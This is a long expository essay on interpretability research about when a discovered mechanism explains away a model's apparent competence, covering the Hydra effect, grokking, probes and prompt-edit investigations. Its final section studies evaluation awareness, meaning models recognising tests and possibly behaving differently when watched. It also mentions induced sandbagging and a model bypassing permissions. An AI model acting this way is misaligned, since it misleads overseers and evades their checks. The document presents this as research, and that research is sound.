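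Coverage often fails because researchers study a mechanism on short, uniform prompts, while the behaviour that impressed people occurred in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, to find a feature linked to refusal in text formatted as a chat. The finding did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

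An average can also hide poor coverage. If disabling a mechanism lowers accuracy by 10 points, the mechanism may have mattered a little everywhere, or it may have been essential to a tenth of the answers and irrelevant to the rest. Barez and colleagues therefore measure coverage as the share of inputs on which the intervention has at least some minimum effect, though they acknowledge that the choice of minimum is somewhat arbitrary. When a finding is used to explain behaviour away, the sample of inputs matters more than the exact minimum, and it should come from the tests or conversations that people originally cited as evidence of competence.

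### No backup mechanism does the same work

If researchers disable a suspected shortcut and the model still gives the right answer, another part of the model may have taken over the shortcut's role. The result therefore doesn't prove either that the shortcut was never responsible or that the model has the competence.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, showed how this happens in a 32-layer language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that score changes when the experimenters disable the layer and let later layers respond. To disable a layer, they replaced its output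 with outputs it had produced for other prompts.

In most layers, the total effect of disabling the layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer also deprives later layers of its output. In one example, after the part of layer 18 that moves information between words was disabled, the corresponding part of layer 20 contributed much more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the leading word also lowered it less after an earlier layer was disabled.

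At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer adds 10 units to the score of the right answer, disabling it would therefore lower that score by only about 3. An experimenter who looked only at the final output would greatly underestimate how much the layer normally contributes. The 70% figure comes from scores for single words in one model from 2023 and may differ for other models and tasks. Because the compensation was incomplete, disabling a component still gives some information about its importance.

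Nobody knows why the effect develops. Earlier researchers had suggested *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, as the cause, but this model was trained without it.

In the noisy-OR model, the leak includes any undiscovered route to passing. Suppose a shallow backup gives a model without the competence a 50% chance of passing after researchers remove the known shortcut. A pass then raises the probability of competence to only 0.47, instead of 0.89. Passing after the removal of one shortcut is good evidence of competence only if no other shallow mechanism could have produced the pass.

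If the shortcut would have produced the answer on its own, the answer is weak evidence of competence, even if the model has a backup mechanism that would have given the same answer.

Researchers can look for backups by measuring each component's direct effect in the intact model, then disabling the mechanism along with any component whose direct effect grows in response. If the shortcut depends on a known cue, removing the cue from the input is simpler, because no part of the model can then use it.

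### The account predicts behaviour on new inputs

A claim that a model relies on a shortcut implies that the model will fail where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The probabilities of failing a test without the shortcut's cue depend on this assumption. Those probabilities are needed to show that the model lacks the competence, beyond undermining a result that seemed to demonstrate it. The best way to test the assumption is to predict how the model will respond in such cases before collecting the new responses.

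Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied 270 small networks trained to judge strings of parentheses. In the training data, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string had unequal numbers. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all of them reached at least 99% accuracy. Each network's answers on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers but bad nesting, showed which rule it had learned.

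Most networks followed one of the two rules, but a few accepted any new string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have got half of the unacceptable ones wrong. Li and colleagues think this rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. So a shallow mechanism can be present without explaining any of the observed successes.

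They then tried to predict each network's rule using only its internal activity on familiar strings. They looked at *attention heads*, the components that determine which parts of the input a network draws on. Some heads picked out the places where nesting broke down, and networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

But the heads that predicted the rule didn't always carry it out. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns, networks with one type of head got worse at applying the nesting rule to new strings, as expected, but networks with another, much more common type got better, so those heads had been interfering with the rule. Because an internal pattern can be a reliable sign of a rule even if it works against the rule, researchers still have to intervene on the mechanism to show that the model uses it.

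An experimenter who tested the interventions only on familiar strings would have thought that the attention patterns hardly mattered. Disabling them reduced accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms handle familiar inputs but become unreliable on others, though they haven't identified any such mechanisms.

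### Two proposed standards

Researchers have proposed general standards for interpretability that overlap with these assumptions. Joshi and colleagues want claims to match the evidence on Judea Pearl's *causal hierarchy*, which has three levels:

- **Association:** whether two things occur together. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there.
- **Intervention:** what happens on average when someone changes something. If altering the activations changes how often a model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions.
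- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened in a particular case. For a prompt that got a model to comply with a harmful request, the question is which change would have made it refuse that same prompt.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the methods supported. They classified claims largely by their verbs, but a researcher who writes that a layer "encodes" a concept may mean only that a probe can find the concept there. The study therefore measures loose wording at least as much as bad inference.

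Explaining away a behaviour can require interventional or counterfactual evidence, depending on the claim. Showing that a model usually passes a test by using a shortcut requires interventions across many inputs. The claim that a particular answer came from the shortcut is counterfactual, and Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled data.

That seems too pessimistic for neural networks. A researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt with a single change, whereas a doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. McGrath and colleagues point out that the full causal structure of a network is known, down to individual parameters. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. Disabling a layer may remove the right answer if the later layers are held fixed, but the answer may survive if they are free to respond.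 Both results are correct, so anyone making a claim about what the model "would have" answered has to specify which experiment they mean.

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability findings should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate four common families of methods, and none clearly meets all three criteria. Attention maps fail all three. Probing is reproducible but gets a "maybe" on the other two.

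Reproducing a finding does little to rule out an artefact, since researchers can repeatedly find sentiment in randomised networks. It also doesn't show which explanation is right. Both descriptions of the neuron in the translation example would hold up in repeated studies of similar text, and Lee and colleagues use predictions about new text to distinguish them.

A test of prediction is better at catching results that hold only for familiar inputs, but the attention heads that interfered with the nesting rule would have passed it, so the causal hierarchy is the better guide to whether a model uses a mechanism. Neither standard directly tests whether the mechanism accounts for the particular successes that people took as evidence, so that needs a separate check.

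### CHIVE and what prompt edits can check

Anthropic's CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) looks for the causes of a model's behaviour by editing prompts (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, *Would this change your answer?*, 2026). It first collects 30 responses from the model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit. A separate judge rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

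In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) gives a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, typically as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, but "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

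Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. It could follow the code when the names weren't misleading, so the discovery explains away the original error, which had looked like evidence that it couldn't.

Another investigation found an innocent cause for behaviour that looked dishonest. A model had invented a file name when using a tool. Its instructions barred it from writing anything besides the tool call. Without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

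Prompt edits guard well against artefacts because they measure what the model writes rather than what a probe can extract. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as effective only if it changes the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 7,000 comparisons. Experimenters can also add a cue to prompts that lacked it to test whether it is enough to produce the behaviour, and they can test predictions about new prompts directly.

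They are weaker evidence of which account is right, since one edit can change several things at once. The pipeline uses AI judges to filter out such cases when it builds test questions. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they treat only the measured results as established. The evidence covers only the prompts someone has tried.

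Editing a prompt can show that a model's behaviour depends on the parameter names, but not which internal process uses them, so it can't confirm that a particular circuit is responsible. Removing a cue disables every internal route that needs it, but if the prompt contains two cues and either is enough to produce the behaviour, removing one may change nothing.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the results to test three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.8 was given a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The result held for two target models and for predictors from three companies.

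The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool, which describes activations in ordinary language, explicitly stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The question was about interventions, but the tools supplied associations, which are one level lower in Pearl's hierarchy.

The result doesn't cover methods that intervene on a model's activations. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Most of the behaviours were also simple, and more complicated ones may leave clearer traces.

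Still, the result bears on how AI companies use such tools. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss a recent system card (the report a company publishes about a new model), which claimed that a model had viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until someone tests them with an intervention.

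Researchers sometimes cannot edit a model's input to remove one possible cause of its behaviour without changing something else. For example, a model might behave well because it internally represents the situation as a likely test, even if its output never mentions one. Almost any edit that removes this representation will have other effects too. Researchers then have to intervene on the model's internal states, where artefacts and backup mechanisms are harder to rule out.

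| Assumption | How it fails | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism is not an artefact | The method finds the same thing in a random network | Run the method on networks with random weights; shuffle the labels |
| The account is the right one | A principled account fits the same data | Find inputs or interventions on which the accounts disagree; repeat with new seeds and settings |
| The model uses the mechanism | The information is present but idle | Disable or swap the information, and compare with random components of the same size |
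| The mechanism is enough | It shifts the output without producing the answer | Keep only the mechanism active; add the cue where it doesn't belong |
| It covers the relevant inputs | It works on simple prompts but not on those that counted as evidence | Measure the effect input by input on the original tests or conversations |
| No backup does the same work | Another component takes over and hides the effect of removal | Measure direct effects; disable several components together; remove the cue from the input |
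| It predicts behaviour on new inputs | The account holds only for familiar inputs | State predictions in advance for cases where the shortcut and the competence give different answers |

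## Whether a simple mechanism rules out competence or constitutes it

Explaining away requires two causes, either of which could have produced the behaviour. A discovered mechanism may be an alternative cause to the competence, or it may be how the competence works. The two are easy to confuse because every ability consists of parts that lack it, just as a mathematician can do algebra although no single neuron in her brain can.

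### A network that memorised first and added later

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network that illustrates both possibilities. The network memorised sums before it learned to add by rotation. It adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and starts again from 0 at 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17 rather than 130. Nanda's group trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

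The network memorised the training data during roughly the first 1,400 passes through it. A circuit for addition formed between then and about pass 9,400, but the network still did badly on new pairs. By pass 14,000 the memorised answers had faded and accuracy on new pairs was close to 100%. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) proposes that memorising and generalising circuits are the only two kinds that matter for the network's errors, which makes this an unusually clean example.

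The addition circuit treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes a × k/113 of a full turn, and the network represents that angle by its sine and cosine. It then finds the angle of the sum using the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching one for sines. Finally, it compares the angle of the sum with the angle of every possible answer by taking the cosine of the difference. This cosine is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others.

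A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. For 50 + 80 with k = 14, the right answer of 17 scores 1, but 25 scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and combines their scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the network's predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five improved them.

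### What makes a mechanism a rival

Suppose someone tests the network only on its training pairs, and it gets them all right at both pass 1,400 and pass 14,000. Finding the memorised table at pass 1,400 explains the success away, because a network with that table would pass the test whether or not it could add. But finding the rotations at pass 14,000 supports the conclusion that the network can add, because any network that carries them out correctly for every pair can do so.

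A mechanism is therefore a rival to a competence if a model could have the mechanism without the competence, and the mechanism would still produce the behaviour. The table meets both conditions, but the rotations don't meet the first. For the rotations, P(C|S), the probability of the competence given the mechanism, is close to 1, so finding them is strong evidence for the competence.

Each step in the network only multiplies or adds stored sines and cosines, and no single step amounts to addition with wrap-around, as the near tie between 17 and 25 shows. The network as a whole can still have that ability, because otherwise, by the same reasoning, nothing made of parts could have any ability.

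### Morgan's Canon and parsimony

In 1894 the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that psychologists should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can account for what it did. Psychologists now call this rule Morgan's Canon. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him discover the trick by accident and gradually get quicker at it, but a visitor might have thought that the dog understood latches.

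The corresponding view of AI is that language models only match statistical patterns in words. Beckmann and Queloz compare this view to "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that seems intelligent because it stores a vast table of inputs and outputs. Someone who applied Morgan's Canon to Nanda's network would start by assuming that it stored a table too.

That is a reasonable assumption while the network has been given only its training pairs. But Morgan's Canon is a reason to prefer the lower faculty only if that faculty can explain the behaviour, and a table of training pairs can't explain nearly perfect accuracy on new ones. Morgan later added that we can appeal to a higher faculty if we have independent evidence of it.

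It is also unclear which mechanism is simpler. A table is easier to describe than a set of trigonometric identities, but it required larger weights (the numbers that training adjusts) overall. Training penalised large weights, and their total size fell sharply as the rotations replaced the table. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never learned to handle new pairs. A preference for simplicity, measured by the size of the weights, therefore produced the competence.

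A mechanism can also look complicated because researchers are analysing it with the wrong tool. Networks that learn multiplication with wrap-around turn it into addition by writing numbers as powers. If numbers wrap around at 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. These networks seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this was an artefact of analysing them with a tool suited to addition. With the right tool, the network's representation again reduces to a few frequencies.

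Morgan's Canon is therefore better as a starting point than as a way to settle a dispute. It can justify a low prior for competence, which new evidence may overcome.

### Matching outputs without matching minds

Another debunking argument is that outputs alone can't show cognition if a system without cognition can produce the same outputs. This argument doesn't depend on the mechanism being simple. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) uses it against Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur's developers consider it a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring matching mechanisms from matching behaviour.

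Their test case is a game in which a player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. The player then chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

Da Pelo and colleagues gave five general-purpose language models reference material about the game's rewards and measured how well they predicted people's choices. The best, Llama 4 Maverick, gave the person's actual choice a typical probability of about 58%. Centaur managed 60%, a psychological model built for the game 54%, and a coin toss would manage 50%. (These percentages convert their average log scores into probabilities. The comparison with Centaur is rough because its probabilities came from a different method.)

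They also checked Centaur against four features that theories of human learning would require for the game. It had only one, the ability to keep earlier information available. It had no human-like memory limit, did not adjust itself after each reward, and did not explicitly combine the rockets' probabilities with the value of each planet.

This is good evidence that Centaur's predictions don't prove it has a human-like mechanism. It is much weaker evidence that a system can succeed without any cognition, because the comparison systems were themselves language models. The dispute is over whether such models have cognitive abilities, so calling them non-cognitive assumes the answer. A lookup table that did equally well would have been stronger evidence.

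A control experiment doesn't fix this. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed each trial's reward information from the reference material, the two models for which they report results performed close to chance. That shows that the predictions depended on the rewards, but not that the models used them shallowly, since a person who learned from rewards would also need to know what they were.

Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems to aeroplanes, which can fly but are a poor guide to how birds fly because they use different means. Likewise, the rotations in Nanda's network conflict with the claim that it adds column by column, as schoolchildren do, but not with the claim that it adds. Da Pelo and colleagues similarly regard Centaur's predictive success as evidence of "functional competence".

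### Unfamiliar methods

Confusing those two claims leads to mechanistic chauvinism, which Millière and Rathkopf sum up in the slogan "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds." They think human abilities are a sensible place to start, but what matters is whether a model has learned a robust strategy that generalises. They also decline to define competence by physical make-up, because requiring a biological brain would settle the question without any experiment.

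*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) finds that networks similar to Nanda's often learn a different procedure for modular addition, sometimes in several imperfect copies that run in parallel. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the frequencies each part of a network uses depend on its random starting values. Yet *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. Anyone who says competence requires a particular mechanism therefore has to specify the level of detail at which a network must match it.

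Rejecting chauvinism doesn't mean accepting every unfamiliar method. The memorised table is unlike human addition too, and it fails on new pairs.

### Factors that hide a competence

Millière and Rathkopf also warn about the opposite error of overlooking an *auxiliary factor* that made a competent model fail. They complain that researchers readily infer incompetence from a language model's failures but seldom infer competence from its successes.

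One kind of auxiliary factor is an extra demand in the task. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, or by checking which sentence it gives the higher probability. Models often do better on the second test, because the first also requires explicit judgments about grammar. Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. In one study of deeply nested sentences, people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did as well as people or better.

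A model may also have too little computation available to answer correctly. Millière and Rathkopf tested one that can repeat its internal processing before answering. In one question, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to get larger jars because something was too big. With only a few repetitions, the model answered that the jars were too big, and with more it correctly chose the glow sticks.

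The remaining kind is interference from another mechanism. Their main example is Nanda's network. While its addition circuit was forming, the network had learned more than its failures on new pairs suggested. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes those failures to noise from the memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues could track the circuit during this period because they had already studied the finished network and knew which frequencies to look for. An observer at pass 5,000 would have seen a network that failed on new pairs, and would have had no obvious way to find the circuit inside it. Anyone deciding whether to use the network at that stage would have been right not to rely on it.

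A more general worry is that a defender can blame almost any failure on an auxiliary factor. Such explanations are useful when they lead to testable predictions. For example, models that were good at letter analogies, such as working out how ABC becomes ABE, did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some people concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly without tools. If they are right, models should recover when they can use a program to count, and if the models still fail, the explanation is wrong.

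### Explanations that fit everything

When an explanation is supposed to make a mental ability superfluous, Grzankowski and colleagues ask whether it competes with the mental explanation and whether it is better. Many popular debunking explanations fail both tests.

"It only multiplies matrices" is true of Nanda's network at every stage of training, so it can't explain why the network failed on new pairs at pass 1,400 and succeeded at pass 14,000. "It memorised the examples" explains the failure and could have been used to predict it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that explanations like "it only multiplies matrices" fit any output, so they can't be used to predict a particular one. Such explanations assume less than a mental explanation does, but parsimony should decide between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good.

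The explanation "it only predicts the next word" has the same problem. The best way to continue "2 + 2 =" is to work out the sum, so a model trained to predict words could still learn arithmetic. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the prediction that models will fail when someone rewords the problem comes from a further claim, that the model relies on superficial patterns. A critic might attribute this prediction to the next-word explanation itself, but next-word training could produce either a model that relies on such patterns or one that doesn't.

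In other debunking arguments, critics claim that a model can't have an ability because of how it was trained. The linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues have argued that language models can't understand what they write, partly because their training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that models might still learn to represent people's intentions from text or from human feedback, and that critics need to show otherwise. Nanda's network supports their caution, because it learned to use circles and angles from training data that contained only sums and their answers.

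But their first question is too strict if it treats two explanations as competing only when accepting one requires rejecting the other. By that standard, the memorised table and the addition circuit never competed, since the network had both for thousands of passes. Yet the table still weakened the evidence of competence from the training pairs. As in the noisy-OR calculation, a mechanism can explain away a success without ruling out the competence, as long as it could have produced that success alone.

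### Why internal findings need behavioural tests

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that looking inside a model can't settle these disputes without further testing. Their main example is belief. Researchers have trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and some take success as a sign that the model has beliefs. But a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so the same probe result could reflect either state.

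Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by how each varies across situations. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends on what is practical. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to observe what a model does as the evidence and the stakes vary.

They borrow two comparisons from neuroscience. The first is that nobody who studied an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. In the second, scientists studying how certain fish use electric fields first applied signals to the whole fish. They realised that prey produces much narrower signals only after they watched the fish hunt. When they tried those signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

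Friedman and Duede want *severe* tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. Nanda's network passed one by correctly adding about 8,900 new pairs of numbers. A network that had only memorised its examples would have got about 79 of them right by guessing. The waves in the weights of Nanda's network count as a way of adding partly because the network gets those new sums right.

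But behaviour isn't always the better guide. At pass 9,000, tests on new pairs would have missed an addition circuit that was already well developed. Friedman and Duede also don't show that internal methods could never tell belief from acceptance. A researcher could change the stakes and run the probe in each situation. Friedman and Duede admit that designing suitable data for this is a research task, so their argument is mainly against looking inside a model in too few situations.

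### Generalisation as the criterion

These arguments support a common criterion. A mechanism constitutes a competence if it generalises as the competence would, and it is a rival explanation if it produces the observed successes but fails on other inputs the competence would handle. To apply the criterion, researchers work out what the mechanism would do across the whole range of the competence, then test the model on inputs where the mechanism and the competence would give different answers.

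The table applies this to four mechanisms that a network like Nanda's might have. The figures for lookup tables assume that the network guesses when it has no stored answer.

| Mechanism | Training pairs right | New pairs right | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of the training pairs | All | About 1% | Rival |
| The same table, ignoring the order of the two numbers | All | About 31% | Rival |
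| Rotations | Nearly all | Nearly all | Constitutes the competence |
| A table of all 12,769 pairs | All | No new pairs exist | None |

The second row shows why "new" has to mean more than unseen. If the training pairs are a random 30%, about 30% of the remaining pairs are training pairs in reverse order. A network could get those right without being able to add. Grzankowski and colleagues raise the same problem for language models, where a supposedly new question may differ from one in the training data only in the characters' names. They add that nobody has a good theory of how different a question must be to count as new.

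The criterion also has to allow for occasional failures. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Some earlier language models made the same mistake. Nobody concludes from this mistake that people can't reason, so one failure of this kind shouldn't settle whether a model can.

The criterion leaves several cases undecided. The complete table in the last row is right for every possible input, so no test of its answers could distinguish it from addition. Beckmann and Queloz would still deny it the highest form of understanding, which they think requires a principle that connects the separate facts. This adds a requirement about how a system gets its answers. The problem matters less for tasks with an enormous range of inputs, because no real table could cover them all.

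The criterion also needs an agreed range. Nanda's network can add numbers from 0 to 112, but it can't receive the number 113 or switch to a 12-hour clock. It therefore passes if the competence is addition that wraps around at 113, and fails if the competence is addition in general. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. It also arises for belief. People often feel discomfort when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and if that discomfort is part of what belief is, a system without emotions has no beliefs. If belief only requires making simple choices that depend on the situation, a chess computer has beliefs. More experiments won't decide which definition to use. Where a mechanism covers only part of an agreed range, as a large collection of arithmetic rules might, competence is a matter of degree.

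Finally, some mental states, such as experiences, don't consist in getting answers right. Language models are trained on human writing, which contains many descriptions of what experiences are like. Grzankowski and colleagues think that this training plausibly explains a model's reports of experience, and that this explanation does compete with the explanation that the model has experiences. Even if the model described experiences convincingly in every new conversation, so that its mechanism generalised perfectly, the reports could still come from the training alone.

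## Evaluation awareness and the format of test questions

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it rather than using it. A model with this ability could behave well during safety tests and differently afterwards, so researchers have looked for it in what models write and in their activations. Much of the evidence comes from comparing benchmark questions with ordinary chats, which also differ in format. For example, multiple-choice questions have lettered options, unlike a request for help with an email. A model could use such differences to tell the two apart without recognising that the benchmark questions are a test.

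### Transcripts and probes

In 2025 Joe Needham and his colleagues asked leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. They measured success by the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that the models scored about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for people.

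Asking a model whether something looks like a test may put the idea of a test into its input. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. For their main probe, they used pairs of short exchanges that asked whether the model was undergoing an evaluation, with the answer "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They averaged the difference in activations between the two versions to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lay along it.

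On a set of test-like and use-like prompts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.816, and another probe trained on answers to those same prompts had 0.829. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. The probes' scores are slightly inflated because Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose the best of 80 layers, but prompt length and special characters can't explain the whole result.

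The probe also classified most prompts from four deception tests as tests, with shares ranging from 37% to 100%. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that such tests look artificial to models. They also noticed that prompts classified as tests tended to be more structured, and that the probe misclassified some real users' requests that resembled maths benchmarks, including one for the three least common values in a list of numbers.

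### Separating context from format

Devbunova tested whether probes of this kind track the context (test or real use) or the format (benchmark or chat). Crossing the two gives four groups of prompts:

- **Benchmark questions:** questions from three standard benchmarks, which are tests in a test format.
- **Dialogue lines:** the opening lines of conversations in MuTual, a dataset for testing how well models follow dialogue. These stand in for tests in a chat format.
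- **User requests:** the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.
- **Rewritten requests:** user requests that another model had turned into multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The benchmark questions were originally much longer than the user requests (a median of 248 characters against 113), so Devbunova selected user requests to match their lengths. The rewriting sometimes added a filled-in answer, which Devbunova removed. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests before the answers were removed and about 94% afterwards, so the added answers had reduced the measured effect of the format.

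The standard probe, trained on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, learned to separate benchmark questions from user requests. The paired probe learned from a balanced dataset of all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as tests, and how often a probe that tracked only one of the two factors would do so.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines | User requests | Rewritten requests |
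|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would track only format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Would track only context | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow the format pattern almost exactly. Formal language doesn't explain this, because when Devbunova rewrote user requests in an academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified almost none of them as tests.

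Devbunova explains away evidence from inside a network. The standard probe picked up a surface cue, just as BERT did with "not". Any competent language model probably represents the layout of its input, and layout separates the standard probe's training data almost perfectly. The probe would have succeeded whether or not Llama could recognise a test, so the layout completely explains away its success.

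This doesn't show that Llama lacks the ability, and Devbunova doesn't claim that it does. The probe learned the shortcut. Llama may have represented both the layout and the fact of being tested, but nothing in the probe's training data favoured detecting the test over detecting the layout.

The case against the standard probe meets several of the conditions for a valid finding. Changing the format alone was enough to change the probe's output, the design separated layout from tone, and the results were similar in every layer reported. Even if this result were an artefact of probing, that wouldn't support the original interpretation, since a probe might well detect layout in a network with random weights.

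The weakness of Devbunova's study is its narrow coverage. It tested one model with 8 billion parameters, using single messages, whereas Nguyen's model had 70 billion and Needham's transcripts included agents with tools for submitting their work. Devbunova also didn't test Nguyen's probe, which was built from pairs with the same layout and so can't have learned the benchmark format from them. The probe's success on new prompts is weaker evidence that it detects context rather than format, because many of those prompts were benchmark questions and real users' requests, which differ in both.

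The study also can't show whether the model uses what the probes found, because Devbunova only read activations. Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then changed its activations. Steering with the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about being deployed to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that Llama wasn't using this representation to underperform.

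### What the paired probe recovered

Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of a test is doubtful, because every prompt labelled as real use came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations and none of the test prompts did. The probe could have learned to recognise that collection, for example by its topics. The 100% score on dialogue lines makes this more likely, because an isolated opening line contains little to suggest a test.

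Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as a test. This result is poor evidence that the paired probe had found a general signal, although a bare harmful request may not look much like a test. The paired probe needs to be evaluated on tests and user requests from sources outside its training data.

If a user's history question arrived with four lettered options, most people would guess that it came from an exam. A model might make the same inference. The format would then be the clue the model used to recognise a test, and the 94.5% would include reasonable guesses that happened to be wrong. Format is a rival explanation to evaluation awareness only if the model represents the lettered options without drawing any conclusion about being tested.

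The two-by-two design can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both predict the format pattern. A better experiment would keep the lettered options and add a good reason to think that a real user is asking, such as a teacher's note that she is drafting a quiz. This added context should make the model less confident that it is being tested if it had inferred a test from the layout, but not if it had only registered the layout.

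### A test on 37 open models

If format explains much of models' apparent ability to spot tests, they should do badly at it once format stops being a clue. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) checked this on models' own answers in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They studied 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

On 500 of Needham's chat transcripts, 24 of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.789 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.819 for people. Training to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07.

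Nayan and colleagues then ran 32 models on Devbunova's four groups. The instruction-trained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and from 0.644 to 0.491, respectively. Both models were right on more than 90% of the benchmark questions and almost none of the rewritten requests, so their results again followed the format. This partly addresses the limitation of Devbunova's use of a single model, and it confirms a prediction on new models and with a different kind of evidence.

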